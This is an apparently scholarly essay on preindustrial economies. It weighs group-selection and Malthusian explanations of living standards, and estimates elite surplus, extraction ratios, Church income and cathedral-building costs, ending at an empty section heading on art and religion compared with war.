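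Levine and Modica compare this with fifteen periods in the history of India, China and Europe, most of them two to six centuries long. They find one failure, China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, which should have been divided but had a single state. The fourteen successes are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because Levine and Modica decided for themselves whether outsiders and walls were strong or weak in each period, and only two periods are examples of milder states. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The earlier paper counts Song China before 1127 as a hegemony, but the handbook chapter treats the whole Song period as one of competing states.

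### Objections to selection among groups

Many biologists distrust explanations that rely on selection among groups. *My review of E. O. Wilson's The Social Conquest of Earth* (2014), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives two reasons. Genes replace each other much faster than whole groups do, so group selection is usually too slow to matter. And even if group selection did spread a trait that was bad for individuals, such as altruism, selfish people within each group would then outbreed the altruists.

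The review concerns genes and explicitly sets culture aside. Wu, and Levine and Modica, have an answer to the second objection, because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon the practices they discuss. A young man who brings no flowers stays single, and a couple who marry too early lose their neighbours' help. Selfishness within the group then supports the practice instead of undermining it. Much depends on whether neighbours will really punish people who break the rules. In Levine and Modica's model, people lose nothing by shunning others, and Levine and Modica concede that the arrangement might not survive if people did lose something by it.

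Small groups can disappear quickly. Wu cites a study of the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, where warfare destroyed five of fourteen groups in fifty years. At that rate, half of all groups would be gone in about eighty years, whereas households that spent a tenth of their income on luxuries would take some 660 years to fall by half in number relative to thrifty neighbours. But groups may lose wars for many reasons besides spending on luxuries, and large states fall much less often. By Levine and Modica's count, central rule in China broke down only five times in more than two thousand years.

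*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* raises a different problem. It argues that wishful thinking kept biologists from foreseeing that insects selected for small groups would eat each other's young. Levine and Modica are less prone to such thinking. In their theory, selection for free resources would favour late marriage, but it would favour infanticide or slavery just as much if those practices left more grain for the army. Their example of a rule that limits population is to execute any woman who has too many children, along with the children.

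The two theories also disagree about what migration does. Levine and Modica cite work by the economist Jeffrey Ely, in which people spread better institutions by moving to the places that have them. In Wu's theory, people move in the same direction but erode what attracted them. The disagreement is over whether newcomers adopt their hosts' way of life or keep their own. Levine and Modica accept that voluntary migration pushes towards efficiency and suggest that a fuller theory would include both migration and war. If most migrants assimilated, peaceful migration would have helped comfortable societies, and only conquest would have threatened them.

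### A large surplus without slack

If Levine and Modica are right, a society can have a large surplus and no slack. Suppose it produces two hundred sacks of grain when its people need only one hundred, but its ruler must spend the other hundred on soldiers to avoid conquest. Even impressive walls, roads and granaries might include nothing that the ruler was free to give up. High output per person, or high rents, would therefore be evidence only that the society had resources to compete with.

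In the model, the state must keep paying its officials, but what they buy doesn't affect the state. An official who spends his third of the revenue on a chapel or a poet collects taxes just as diligently as one who buys jewels. He therefore has slack even if his state has none, unless a rival for his post spends the same money on armed followers. Incomes like his could have paid for much of the art of preindustrial courts.

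Rulers may have had some slack too, because conquest selects only crudely between states. In the model with ten provinces, suppose two states each have a resistance of 2, outsiders are negligible, and one state diverts 5% of its power to temples. Its resistance falls to 1.9, and the state without temples will rule everything only about 1.26 times as often as its rival. If the diversion is 30%, the ratio rises to about four. War would select against diversion on that scale, but over a few dynasties luck could easily hide the effect of a modest temple budget.

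Even successful conquerors did not stay austere, and they soon learned to enjoy the surplus they had taken over. Levine and Modica think that most hegemonies fell to what they call fanatic bands, whose members give up comfort for a time and so gain more strength than any settled society can sustain. Alexander the Great's followers soon came to prefer the life of rich rulers, and so did the descendants of Genghis Khan.

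## How close ordinary people were to subsistence before 1800

The surplus that rulers spent on soldiers or poets came mostly from farmers, and the rival explanations of preindustrial art and leisure have different implications for how those farmers lived. If competition removed whatever gave no competitive advantage, ordinary people should have had little beyond what they needed to work and raise children. If the Malthusian limit did not apply to luxuries, people should have eaten about the same in every century but might have owned more and more. If windfalls took centuries to disappear, many generations could have lived well in the meantime.

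### The case for stagnation

*A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006) makes the boldest case for stagnation. In its opening chapter (reprinted by a Polish university as *Text for class 3*, 2022), Clark writes that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC, and that most people were poorer. In his account, even England and the Netherlands had only matched Stone Age living standards. He puts life expectancy at thirty to thirty-five years, the same as among hunter-gatherers.

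Clark's main evidence is wages. In *Before the Dawn*, a later defence of the book's argument, Clark and McComb (2021) point out that in about half of the decades between the 1200s and the 1790s, an English labourer's daily wage bought more than it did in 1800. Wages in Italy, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands, the Ottoman Empire and Japan also rose and fell with population, with no clear upward trend.

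In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging* (November 2025), DeLong uses population growth to infer how well people were fed. A well-fed preindustrial population grows by about 1.4% a year, doubling every fifty years, as European settlers did in the Americas. Between 3000 BC and 1500, world population grew by only 0.08% a year. DeLong concludes that typical people were so badly nourished that many of their children died and many women could not conceive. He considers this part of Clark's case "rock solid".

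Slow population growth does not by itself show that people lived near subsistence, because disease could have kept growth just as slow. In *Collections* (2025), a series on peasant life on his blog ACOUP, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux notes that even the richest aristocrats could do very little to save their children from shockingly high mortality. Since those children had plenty of food, hunger cannot be the only reason peasants' children died. Settlers in the Americas had no better medicine than Europeans, but they had more food and also lived farther apart, so their rapid population growth does not show which of the two made the difference. Short skeletons are ambiguous for the same reason, since repeated infections stunt children as well as hunger does.

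### A test across countries

If better technology leads only to more people, countries with better technology should have been more crowded but no richer than others. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tests this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

Hardly anyone recorded technology at the time, so they mainly measure it by the number of years since people in a country took up farming. Early farmers had a long head start in developing writing, metalworking and transport. The analysis also includes a measure of land quality and allows for latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

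Some unknown cause might have produced both early farming and, later, a dense population. To deal with this, Ashraf and Galor use an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. Their instrument is the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that lived in each region in prehistory. Regions with many such species took up farming earlier. By the year 1, crops and livestock had spread far from where they originated, so the number of native species should by then have affected population only through when farming began. Ashraf and Galor use only the differences in the timing of farming that the number of species can explain.

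The results fit the theory. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500. The estimated effect using the instrument, which is available for 96 countries, is about 2.1%. The table compares the results for population density and income in the only 31 countries with income estimates.

| In 1500, a 1% increase in | Change in population density | Change in income per person |
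|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Productivity of the land | +0.58% | +0.04% |

Neither effect on income is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with 31 countries the estimates are imprecise. The true figure for years of farming could be as high as about 0.43%, which would make a country with twice as long a history of farming about a third richer. Ashraf and Galor also had too few countries to use their instrument for income. The result also depends on comparing countries within the same continent. Louis Putterman had earlier found that countries with a longer history of farming were richer in 1500, but Ashraf and Galor show that this effect disappears once they allow for differences between continents.

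The income figures are partly guesses by the economist Angus Maddison, and people on both sides distrust them. Wu suspects that Maddison assumed a Malthusian world when he made them. Maddison had western European incomes rising from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820, and Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, thinks he took it for granted that life must have improved. Ashraf and Galor repeat their analysis with more weight on the countries that have more income data, and the results for 1500 hardly change. This check helps with missing data, but not with an assumption that runs through all the figures.

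Even if the test is right, it concerns only whether technology made countries richer. Ordinary people could still have lived well above subsistence in some countries and close to it in others, as long as the difference was unrelated to how long their ancestors had farmed.

### Higher estimates for England and Holland

In the last twenty years economic historians have replaced many of Maddison's guesses with detailed estimates. Clark and McComb report that in one such series, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, English output per person grows by 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1801, roughly tripling. A similar series for the Netherlands rises to 2.75 times its 1347 level by the 1790s. By contrast, Wu notes that the new estimates for Italy and Spain show stagnation and even decline.

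If output per person really tripled, medieval English people were as poor as people in the poorest countries today, which Clark and McComb think is impossible. Since daily wages did not rise, the growth must have come largely from people working more days. By one estimate, they worked only about 100 days in 1360.

They check this against what workers ate. Medieval employers sometimes paid workers less when they fed them. If a carpenter earned 4 pence without food and 2½ pence with it, a day's food cost 38% of his wage. In the records from 1350 to 1602, this share averages 41%, almost the same as in 1834. A man who worked 100 days a year and ate equally well on the other 265 would have spent 150% of his earnings on food for himself alone, so workers either worked many more than 100 days or ate far worse on their days off.

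People in late medieval England also ate well. In the late fifteenth century, the food employers gave a farm worker each day was worth about 69% more, after adjusting for prices, than in the 1830s. He could not have eaten 69% more calories, so he must have had more meat, cheese and ale. Exeter had nine sellers of meat and fish for every thousand people in 1377, compared with about four in 1850. Medieval English skeletons are as tall as those of 1800, and their chemistry indicates a diet rich in animal protein. Peasant houses also had two to three times as much floor space as the new income estimates imply.

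Most of this evidence comes from the century and a half after the Black Death, when wages are agreed to have been high. The records of workers' meals begin in 1350, so they are not evidence of whether people were poor in 1270. The best evidence from before the plague is the number of food sellers in Lincoln and Winchester, which had between 1.2 and 2.2 sellers of meat, fish or dairy products for each baker. The ratio in English marriage records from 1837 to 1879 is 1.2. These ratios would be surprising if incomes had tripled between the two periods, though medieval households may have bought less of their bread from bakers.

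Bouscasse and colleagues use a different method, comparing English wages with population, and their results suggest a compromise. By 1630, after the long recovery from the plagues, both wages and population were almost the same as in 1300. If people had become more productive in between, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, and then grew by 2% a decade until 1800, or by about half in total.

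Their wage figures are Clark's, so their support for him is not fully independent. Still, ordinary English people probably ate no better in 1800 than in 1300, though they may have had more cloth, pottery, tea and sugar. The model with bread and flowers allows that kind of growth, which would explain why historians who study diets and historians who add up total output reach such different conclusions.

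### How strongly population responded

The Malthusian loop depends on population growing faster when people are better off. Economists have found this effect in European records, but it is weak. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports that they often find a significant relationship between income and population growth, but that the evidence gives little support to an "iron law of wages". Wu says that income and population growth were poorly correlated in England, and that defenders of the theory reply that even a weak force can dominate in the long run if it always acts in the same direction.

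In the model, a windfall has a half-life of ln 2/((1−γ)δ) years, where δ is the strength of the demographic response and 1−γ is how much income falls when population rises. Halving δ doubles the time population takes to catch up but does not change the level it finally reaches.

Bouscasse and colleagues put 1−γ at about 0.7. If people always worked the same number of days, their estimate of δ is 0.003 a year. If people worked fewer days after the Black Death, their incomes rose by less than their wages did, so the same population growth implies a stronger response to income, and the estimate of δ is 0.009. The formula gives half-lives of 330 and 110 years for these two estimates, close to the full model's 355 and about 115. The lower estimate of δ is too imprecise to rule out no response at all.

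Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, estimates that half the gap between income and subsistence closes in about four generations, or 99 years. Averaging earlier studies of England, he assumes that a 1% rise in income increases the number of surviving children in the next generation by 0.35%, of which 0.22% comes from earlier marriage and more births and 0.13% from better survival. He also assumes that a 1% rise in population lowers income by 0.5% (1−γ in his model), so the gap shrinks by 17.5% each generation. Even with the strongest responses in the literature, the half-life is at least 54 years.

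He also lists half-lives from other studies. They range from 29 years, in a study of seventeen countries by Madsen and colleagues, to 431 years, in a study of England by Crafts and Mills. The last two columns of the table give the share of a windfall that remains, measured as the proportional gap between income and subsistence.

| Estimate | Half-life in years | Left after 100 years | Left after 300 years |
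|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, 17 countries | 29 | 9% | under 1% |
| Deseau, England | 99 | 50% | 12% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, days worked vary | 115 | 55% | 16% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, days worked fixed | 355 | 82% | 56% |
| Crafts and Mills, England | 431 | 85% | 62% |

Deseau distrusts the 29-year figure because much of the data behind it is interpolated, with values filled in for the years between known ones. His own analysis of income records from twelve countries again points to about a century. So the 139 years in the model's first example was a fair choice, and if it is wrong, it is more likely to be too short than far too long.

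Bouscasse and colleagues suggest two reasons why the response was so weak. Modest changes in income may not have affected when people married or died very much. Better-off parents may also have spent their money on raising each child better instead of having more children.

### What kept incomes above the minimum

A weak response also makes subsistence income easier to raise. Suppose that some custom or disease lowers population growth by c a year at every level of income. Population is then constant when

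δ ln(y/ȳ) = c

so subsistence income is e^(c/δ) times as high as before. With δ = 0.01, five fewer births per thousand people each year raise it by 65%. Five more deaths per thousand have exactly the same effect. If δ were 0.03, the increase would be only 18%.

Marriage customs in north-western Europe kept births down. Deseau cites studies in which women typically first married between the ages of 24 and 26 and had few children outside marriage. In England about 11% of women never married. Suppose a married woman has a child every two and a half years until she is 40. She has eight children if she marries at 20 and six if she marries at 25. If one woman in nine never marries and the rest marry at 25, the average is 5.3 children per woman, a third fewer than if every woman married at 20.

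Higher wages also led couples to marry earlier in England between 1540 and 1850, as did better living standards in France between 1650 and 1820. This is the response the preventive check requires. Ashraf and Galor cite work by Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda as evidence that higher incomes raised births and lowered deaths in medieval and early modern England. In Deseau's figures, marriage and births account for about three-fifths of the total response. That is hard to reconcile with DeLong's view that the check on the typical family was overwhelmingly the positive one, though DeLong is writing about the whole world since 3000 BC and England may have been unusual. Elsewhere, in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, he allows that customs mattered, calling subsistence "as much a sociological as a biomedical and nutritional concept".

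Disease also kept wages up by reducing the population. Bouscasse and colleagues find that something other than low income kept holding down England's population from the early fourteenth century until about 1500. A labourer in 1400 could buy eighteen pounds of wheat with a day's pay, partly because population grew slowly and partly because plague kept returning after the Black Death.

The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that the Black Death also changed Europe in ways that kept death rates high. Survivors earned more and spent some of it on manufactured goods, which drew more people into unhealthy towns. They also paid more tax, which princes spent on wars. Armies and merchants spread disease. The additional deaths helped keep incomes high.

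Deaths in towns could explain only a small part of the rise in incomes. In the early seventeenth century, deaths in northern European towns exceeded births by 0.33% of their population a year. If a tenth of all people lived in towns, this reduced the growth of the whole population by 0.03 percentage points a year. With δ = 0.01, that would raise incomes by about 3%. War and the epidemics that came with it would have to account for most of the rise.

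A society could be comfortable for centuries without its people being more productive, either because women married late or because children died of smallpox, and recorded incomes would look the same in both cases.

### Whether the long run ever arrived

Devereaux makes a fuller case against the Malthusian view in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He writes that ordinary people did better under Rome than under Sparta, and readers often reply that this cannot have mattered, because population growth would soon have made both equally poor. He accepts that this follows from Malthus's premises given unlimited time, which farmers did not have.

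Devereaux writes that "the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter". Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and complex states with large cities are about 5,000 years old. Farmers were still beginning to cultivate large parts of the American plains and the Eurasian steppe within the last 150 years. World population kept growing throughout, and industrialization changed the conditions before it could settle at a ceiling.

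Single regions could fill up sooner, and he agrees that wages often fell as population grew and rose after a plague. But he doubts that overcrowding caused the plagues. The Black Death would probably have killed nearly as large a share of Europeans if there had been 10% or 15% fewer of them. Better farming methods, more trade, new mills and draught animals, or a less greedy government could give people what he calls "headroom". Population grew so slowly that a new invention, an invasion or an epidemic usually came before it was used up.

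Devereaux's other argument does not depend on timing. Suppose better farming lets the same land feed more people, and population grows until everyone has as little food as before. Some of the extra people can make pots, roof tiles and iron tools, or build aqueducts, instead of farming. Devereaux compares a family eating 3,000 calories per person in a house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean piped water with one eating the same amount in a thatched hut with no pottery. In the simple Malthusian model, the two families are equally well off. He thinks late medieval peasants often owned more than Roman or early medieval ones, even where grain wages had not risen. Whether such goods reached ordinary people depended on who controlled the extra labour, since elites could use it for wars and monuments instead.

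*The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) describes a case that partly supports him. In its model of farmers settling new land, people have plenty of food, sometimes for a long time, and then go hungry quite suddenly when the land is full. Extra land delays this less than one might think. If a hundred settlers grow by 1.4% a year on land that can feed ten thousand, they fill it in about 330 years. Twice as much land would give them only about fifty more years.

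The best Malthusian reply is that a Malthusian world would have looked much as Devereaux describes. If technology keeps improving, the world can support more and more people, so population should keep growing even when it is close to the limit. Steady growth is therefore not evidence that population was far below that limit.

Long booms can occur in a Malthusian economy. DeLong (2023), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, answers Rafael Guthmann, who argues that the rise and fall of cities since 3000 BC reveals three waves of prosperity, each lasting many centuries, and that Malthusians are therefore wrong. DeLong simulates a Malthusian economy with random good and bad years, in which technology improves by 0.05% a year and population grows by 1% a year when income is 40% above subsistence. In one run, chance alone produces a wave in which living standards rise for 500 years, crash, and then hardly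 change for another 400.

DeLong's assumptions imply a δ of about 0.03 and a half-life of only 47 years. With the weaker response that most studies find, chance would produce even longer waves. He writes that the long run can take "up to half a millennium" to arrive, which is very nearly what Devereaux says. (In his *Brief Note*, however, he says that population caught up within "a few generations". On most of the estimates above, that is enough time for only about half of the adjustment.)

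DeLong and Devereaux also nearly agree about comforts. DeLong's 2025 post limits the claim of stagnation to necessities and simple conveniences, and he declines to put any number on luxuries or culture. They now disagree mostly about which part of the story to emphasize. Devereaux is right about the question that started the dispute. If a better government doubled what ordinary people could earn, and half of the gain remained after a century, the difference between Rome and Sparta mattered to everyone who lived under them.

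This reply makes the theory hard to refute. Deseau also concludes from his estimates that incomes can stay high for a very long time without contradicting the Malthusian model. Two prosperous centuries are therefore only weak evidence against it. The evidence would be much stronger if incomes had still not fallen back after five or six centuries.

### Who lived near the limit, and for how long

Food was tightly limited over thousands of years. In the model, population grows at δ ln(y/ȳ) a year, where y is income and ȳ is subsistence income, so we can use the growth rate to estimate how far income was above subsistence on average. With growth of 0.08% a year, income was about 9% above subsistence if δ is 0.009, and about 31% above if δ is 0.003. English values of δ may not apply to ancient Egypt or China, but no plausible value implies that the typical farmer of the last five thousand years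 had plenty of food.

Population growth eroded windfalls too slowly to matter much within one lifetime. A windfall had a half-life of 115 years, so population growth removed only about a sixth of it in thirty years. A couple who married in 1400 and their children could expect to live well all their lives.

How close people were to hunger depended on where they lived. Clark estimates that two pounds of grain a day kept a labourer alive and fit for work. In the later eighteenth century, a day's pay bought nearly eight of these rations in southern England but only about two and a half in India, according to wages compiled by Broadberry and Gupta. An Indian labourer with a wife, children and some days without work had almost nothing to spare unless the rest of the family also earned. An English labourer could afford beer, a wool coat and something for the church. Both may still have been at subsistence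 in the Malthusian sense, which is the income at which a population's births equal its deaths.

The weak response also means that competition between families would have been slow to remove slack among comfortable people. With the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, households that spend a tenth of their income on things that do nothing for survival or children would take about 730 years to halve in number relative to their neighbours, or about 2,200 years if δ is 0.003. Competition could have removed most of an inherited taste for expensive music or worship in the six thousand years or so between the arrival of farming in Britain and 1800. If the taste had spread in the Middle Ages, the households that had it would still have between 62% and 85% of their original numbers relative to the others after 500 years.

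These figures may understate the pressure because they measure how a whole country responded to its average wage, and neighbours compete more directly. A family with more grain after a bad harvest might buy the plot of a family that had spent its savings on a wedding, and the children who inherited the larger farm could marry sooner. National wage and population records cannot show how often that happened.

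## How large the elite surplus was and what was spent on art and religion

Farmers with very little to spare could still support many people who did not farm. Wherever a few families owned the land, they took part of each harvest as rent, and total rent rose as the population grew. Rent probably paid for most palaces and cathedrals, so its size limits how much slack the rich could have had.

### How rent survives population growth

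In the Malthusian model, landowners who compete for labour pay out a share γ of total output in wages and keep the remaining 1−γ as rent. Population settles where the wage equals subsistence income, ȳ, so H farmers earn ȳH between them, and

total rent = ((1−γ)/γ) · ȳH

Rent therefore grows in step with population, and with γ = 0.5 landowners take half of all output.

In the earlier example, a hundred farmers grow 200 sacks of grain, keep one sack each and pay the other hundred in rent. If productivity doubles, there are eventually 400 farmers. They still keep one sack each, but total rent is now 400 sacks.

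A few landowners cannot eat even the original hundred sacks. They use the grain to feed masons, servants, priests and soldiers, and if these people also live on one sack each, the land supports 200 people. Without landlords it could support 400, all farming at subsistence, so private ownership of the land halves the population in this example. Once landowners have their rent, though, feeding a hundred sculptors instead of a hundred soldiers leaves them with fewer soldiers but does not change the population or the number of children raised.

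Landowners would receive about 70% of output, rather than half, if markets were competitive and 1−γ were about 0.7, the English figure from Bouscasse and colleagues. Markets often were not competitive, so we need estimates of the incomes of the rich to find out what they received.

### The extraction ratio

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, estimate income inequality in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. For 18 of these societies, they use social tables, which list each class's size and average income. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, for example, has 31 classes, from lords to paupers and vagrants. For the other ten, they use sources such as tax records and censuses of occupations.

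Milanovic and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0% when everyone has the same income and approaches 100% when one person has all the income. A poor society cannot come close to 100%, because most of its people would starve. The researchers therefore calculate the highest Gini coefficient that would leave everyone alive, which they call the inequality possibility frontier.

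In a society of 100 people who each need 10 units of income to survive, a total income of 2,000 units lets one person take 1,010 while the other 99 live on 10 each. With only two classes, the Gini coefficient is the upper class's share of income minus its share of the population, which here is 50.5% − 1%, or 49.5%. If total income were only 1,050 units, the rich person could take at most 60, and the Gini coefficient could not exceed 4.7%.

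For a large society with a tiny elite, the formula is

maximum Gini = (α − 1)/α

where α is average income divided by the bare minimum. This is also the share of output that nobody needs for survival. The extraction ratio is the measured Gini coefficient divided by the maximum. In the Roman Empire in 14, average income was about 2.11 times the minimum, so the maximum was 1.11/2.11, or 53%. The measured Gini was 39%, which gives an extraction ratio of 75%.

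| Society | Gini | Maximum Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India, 1750 | 49% | 43% | 113% |
| New Spain, about 1790 | 64% | 60% | 106% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 41% | 44% | 94% |
| Roman Empire, 14 | 39% | 53% | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 37% | 53% | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 46% | 83% | 55% |
| Kingdom of Naples, 1811 | 28% | 53% | 54% |
| Java, 1924 | 32% | 67% | 48% |

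The average for all 28 societies is 77%, compared with just under 40% for a typical country around 2000. Ordinary Gini coefficients hardly differ, averaging 46% in the old societies and 41% in the countries that now occupy the same territory. The old societies were much poorer, so a similar Gini coefficient put them much closer to the limit.

Ratios above 100% should not last long. Milanovic and colleagues suggest errors in the data, but they also note that Mughal India and New Spain were notoriously exploitative and that some people there may have been dying of hunger and forced labour. If so, part of what the rich received was income that workers needed to subsist, not surplus.

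Ordinary people may have earned only subsistence income in the Malthusian sense, even though the extraction ratio averaged 77% rather than 100%. The bare minimum in these calculations only keeps a person alive, and Malthusian subsistence income can be much higher. Suppose landowners take half of output and workers earn a subsistence income of one and a half times the bare minimum. Average income is then three times the minimum, the highest possible Gini is 67% and the actual one is 50%. The extraction ratio is 75%, even though the rich leave workers nothing above subsistence income.

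### How far to trust the ratios

Only 12 of the 28 societies date from before 1800, and four from before 1500. The average extraction ratio for those 12 is 79%, so the later cases do not distort the result much. The income figures are a bigger worry, because most of them come from Angus Maddison, and economists on both sides of the Malthusian debate distrust his estimates. If English incomes in 1290 were twice as high as estimated at every level, the Gini coefficient would be the same, but the extraction ratio would fall from 69% to 48%.

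The ratio also depends heavily on the bare minimum, which Milanovic and colleagues set at $300 a year in 1990 prices. Maddison's figure of $400, which was meant to cover somewhat more than physical survival, raises Rome's ratio from 75% to 107%. *Ancient Inequality* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, says that none of its observations would earn the top grade on a standard scale for inequality data.

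Modalsli (2011), in *Inequality and growth in the very long run*, objects that social tables hide the differences within each class. A table for Byzantium puts the average farmer's income only slightly above the average tenant's, but many tenants must have been richer than many farmers. In modern countries, the standard deviation of incomes within an occupation is usually at least as large as the average income. If it equalled the average in the old societies too, Rome's Gini coefficient would be 62% instead of 36%, and China's in 1880 would be 56% instead of 24%. (Both starting figures leave out all differences within classes.)

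These corrections are probably too large. A Gini of 62% would put Rome's extraction ratio at nearly 120%, which could not have lasted unless average income was also higher than Maddison thought. Modalsli finds that the ranking of societies changes fairly little, so the tables are more reliable for ranking societies by inequality than for measuring how unequal each one was.

### What the richest families took

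Social tables can also show directly how much the richest families received. In *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025) build separate tables for each region of the two empires and compare the results with an earlier estimate for the Aztecs.

| Empire | Output above the bare minimum | Income share of the richest 1% | Extraction ratio |
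|---|---|---|---|
| Roman, about 165 | 67% | 19% | 69% |
| Han China, about 2 | 60% | 26% | 80% |
| Aztec, about 1492 | 56% | 42% | 89% |

The Roman elite, about 1.5% of households, received around 23% of all income, or roughly a third of the empire's surplus above the bare minimum. In Han China an elite of about the same size received about half of the surplus, and among the Aztecs the richest 1% received about three-quarters. Rome's ratio of 69% is much higher than its elite's share of the surplus because the Gini coefficient also counts the gap between a comfortable merchant and a poor farmer.

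In these estimates, the largest class in the Roman Empire, 57% of the population, lived on about 1.8 times the bare minimum, and the largest class in Han China lived on about 1.4 times the minimum. Alfani and colleagues had no records of these people's incomes. They estimated total output, subtracted the incomes of the rich, the soldiers and the very poor, and divided the rest in fixed proportions. The figures for ordinary people therefore can't be more reliable than the estimate of total output.

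The difference between the two empires may come from how they treated local elites. The Romans gave provincial families a part in government and encouraged towns to grow. Han emperors distrusted such families and, at least six times, forced many of them to move to the region around the capital. Average income there was about 70% above the empire's average, and no other region came close. Judging Han China by its capital would therefore greatly overstate how well its people lived.

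### Armies, officials and courts

The state took much less than the rich did. Alfani and colleagues put Roman taxes at 5–7% of output, of which about two-thirds, or about 3–5% of output, went to the army. The remaining 2% or so paid for everything else the central government did, including administration and free grain or bread for hundreds of thousands of people in the city of Rome. The emperor's household received about 0.3% of all income.

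Han land and poll taxes took about 10% of an average farm's yield. The Han army cost less than the Roman one, partly because the government called up soldiers only when it needed them, but the empire supported about 130,000 officials. The emperor received about 0.65% of all income.

If the elite received 23% of Roman income and the army cost about 4%, the elite's income was several times the cost of the army. Elite and state income overlap, since some of the elite drew official salaries and most of those outside Italy paid taxes. Still, war does not seem to have absorbed most of the surplus, at least while the empire was secure and near the height of its power. A small kingdom with strong neighbours may have had to spend a much larger share of its income on war.

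The Roman elite spent some of this income on their towns. Alfani and colleagues write that towns depended mainly on their leading families to contribute to the common welfare. A magistrate who paid for a bathhouse that his neighbours could use gained votes and respect. It is hard to say how much of this spending was slack, because a family that refused to pay might have lost its position to one that paid.

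### What the Church received

In medieval Europe, much of the surplus went to the Church. Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, shows that bishops and monasteries held roughly a quarter of the country's land by value. Farmers also owed a tithe, in principle a tenth of everything they produced.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the Church's income. Suppose the tithe takes 10% of farm output and landowners take half of the remaining 90%. If the Church owns a quarter of the land, it receives 10% from the tithe and 11.25% from its land, or about a fifth of farm output.

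The real figure was lower, since people evaded tithes and laymen had taken over some of them. Nor did everything the Church received go to worship. Bishops helped to govern the kingdom and owed the king soldiers for their land, and monasteries gave alms and lodged travellers. But even half of this maximum would be more than the whole Roman state collected in taxes. (In much of Europe this changed with the Reformation, which, as Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman argue, altered how the economy divided its resources between religious and secular uses.)

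### What the cathedrals cost

Great churches are the most famous use of this income, but probably not the largest. The best long series on church building comes from Rijpma and colleagues, and its published version covers Italy, France, England, Germany, Switzerland and the Low Countries. One of those colleagues, van Zanden, considers it probably the best single indicator of economic performance for much of the period from 700 to 1500 (*Church Building in the Middle Ages*, 2020). Building increased after 1000, took off in the twelfth century and fell steeply in the fourteenth. But the series measures the size of churches, not their cost. Rijpma and colleagues leave open whether so much building helped or burdened a fairly poor economy.

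Estimates of labour are less reliable but easier to compare with output. Owen (1989), in *The Economic Legacy of Gothic Cathedral Building*, reports a calculation by H. Thomas Johnson. The accounts of Westminster Abbey show how much labour it took to build, and Johnson scaled this figure to the size of about a hundred other large English churches. He estimated that building them took no more than 1,315 labourers a year on average between 1100 and 1400, less than half a percent of the country's men.

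Owen thinks France devoted a much larger share of its labour to large churches than England did. Builders in northern France put up 80 cathedrals and nearly 500 other churches of similar size in the century after 1170. That was about six times as many as in England, in a third of the time, which implies eighteen times as much labour each year. France had about four times as many people as England. Owen concludes that at least 2.5% of men in northern France worked on such churches in the early thirteenth century, but admits that the estimate rests on "rather heroic assumptions".

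Owen's figure is probably too high, because it comes from treating Johnson's "less than half a percent" as exactly half a percent. Eighteen times Johnson's figure is about 24,000 men. France had about 9.2 million people in 1200, and if three in ten were adult men, the builders were less than 1% of adult men. However, most of the building was in the north, so the share there could have been about 2%.

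In *How many built all the churches?* (Creation of Gothic, 2021), the architectural historian John James estimates that a tenth of the people around Paris were in some way involved in church building in 1200. He starts with 3,400 builders, quarrymen and carters, then multiplies by five to include the people who fed and clothed them, by more than four to include families, and by about three to allow for buildings that have disappeared. Without the suppliers and families, the total is about 10,000 workers in a population of just over two million. This may be an underestimate, because James converts modern building costs into workers at modern wages, and medieval builders had no powered machinery.

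Amy Denning's student thesis, *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?*, gives a far higher figure of 21.5% of the region's economy for 150 years.

| Estimate | Place and period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, cited by Owen | England, 1100–1400 | Labourers on large churches | Under 0.5% of men |
| Owen | Northern France, early 1200s | Labourers on large churches | About 2.5% of men |
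| James | Paris region, about 1200 | Builders, quarrymen and carters | About 0.5% of all people |
| Denning | Paris region, 1100–1250 | Cost of Gothic churches | 21.5% of the economy |

Denning's figure is hard to believe. If landowners took half of output, these churches would have used up more than two-fifths of all rent for a century and a half. She also attributes only a small part of the cost to labour, when most of it should have been labour, since stone and timber are worth little until somebody cuts and moves them. The other estimates suggest that large churches cost about 1% of output in an ordinary region and perhaps 2–3% in the busiest region at its peak.

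Even these figures may overstate what other activities lost. Owen compares cathedral building to modern public works, which employ people who would otherwise have no work. Farm workers had less to do in winter, so carting stone then need not have reduced the harvest. Owen also argues that masons' techniques spread to town halls and fortifications, and that the Church's financial needs helped banking develop. But skilled masons worked on churches for years at a time, and a kingdom that wanted better fortifications could have had them build those instead.

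Evidence from Italy suggests that church building depended on what people had left after feeding themselves. *Holy Growth* (Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026) compares church foundations with income and population since 1328. Before 1861, a lasting rise of 1% in income per person went with about 1.7% more new church floor space. We would expect a figure of this size if churches took a fixed share of the surplus, because in a country that produces two and a half times what its people need, 1% more income means about 1.7% more surplus. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is also compatible with a true figure of 0.2% or 3%.

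### Art and religion compared with war

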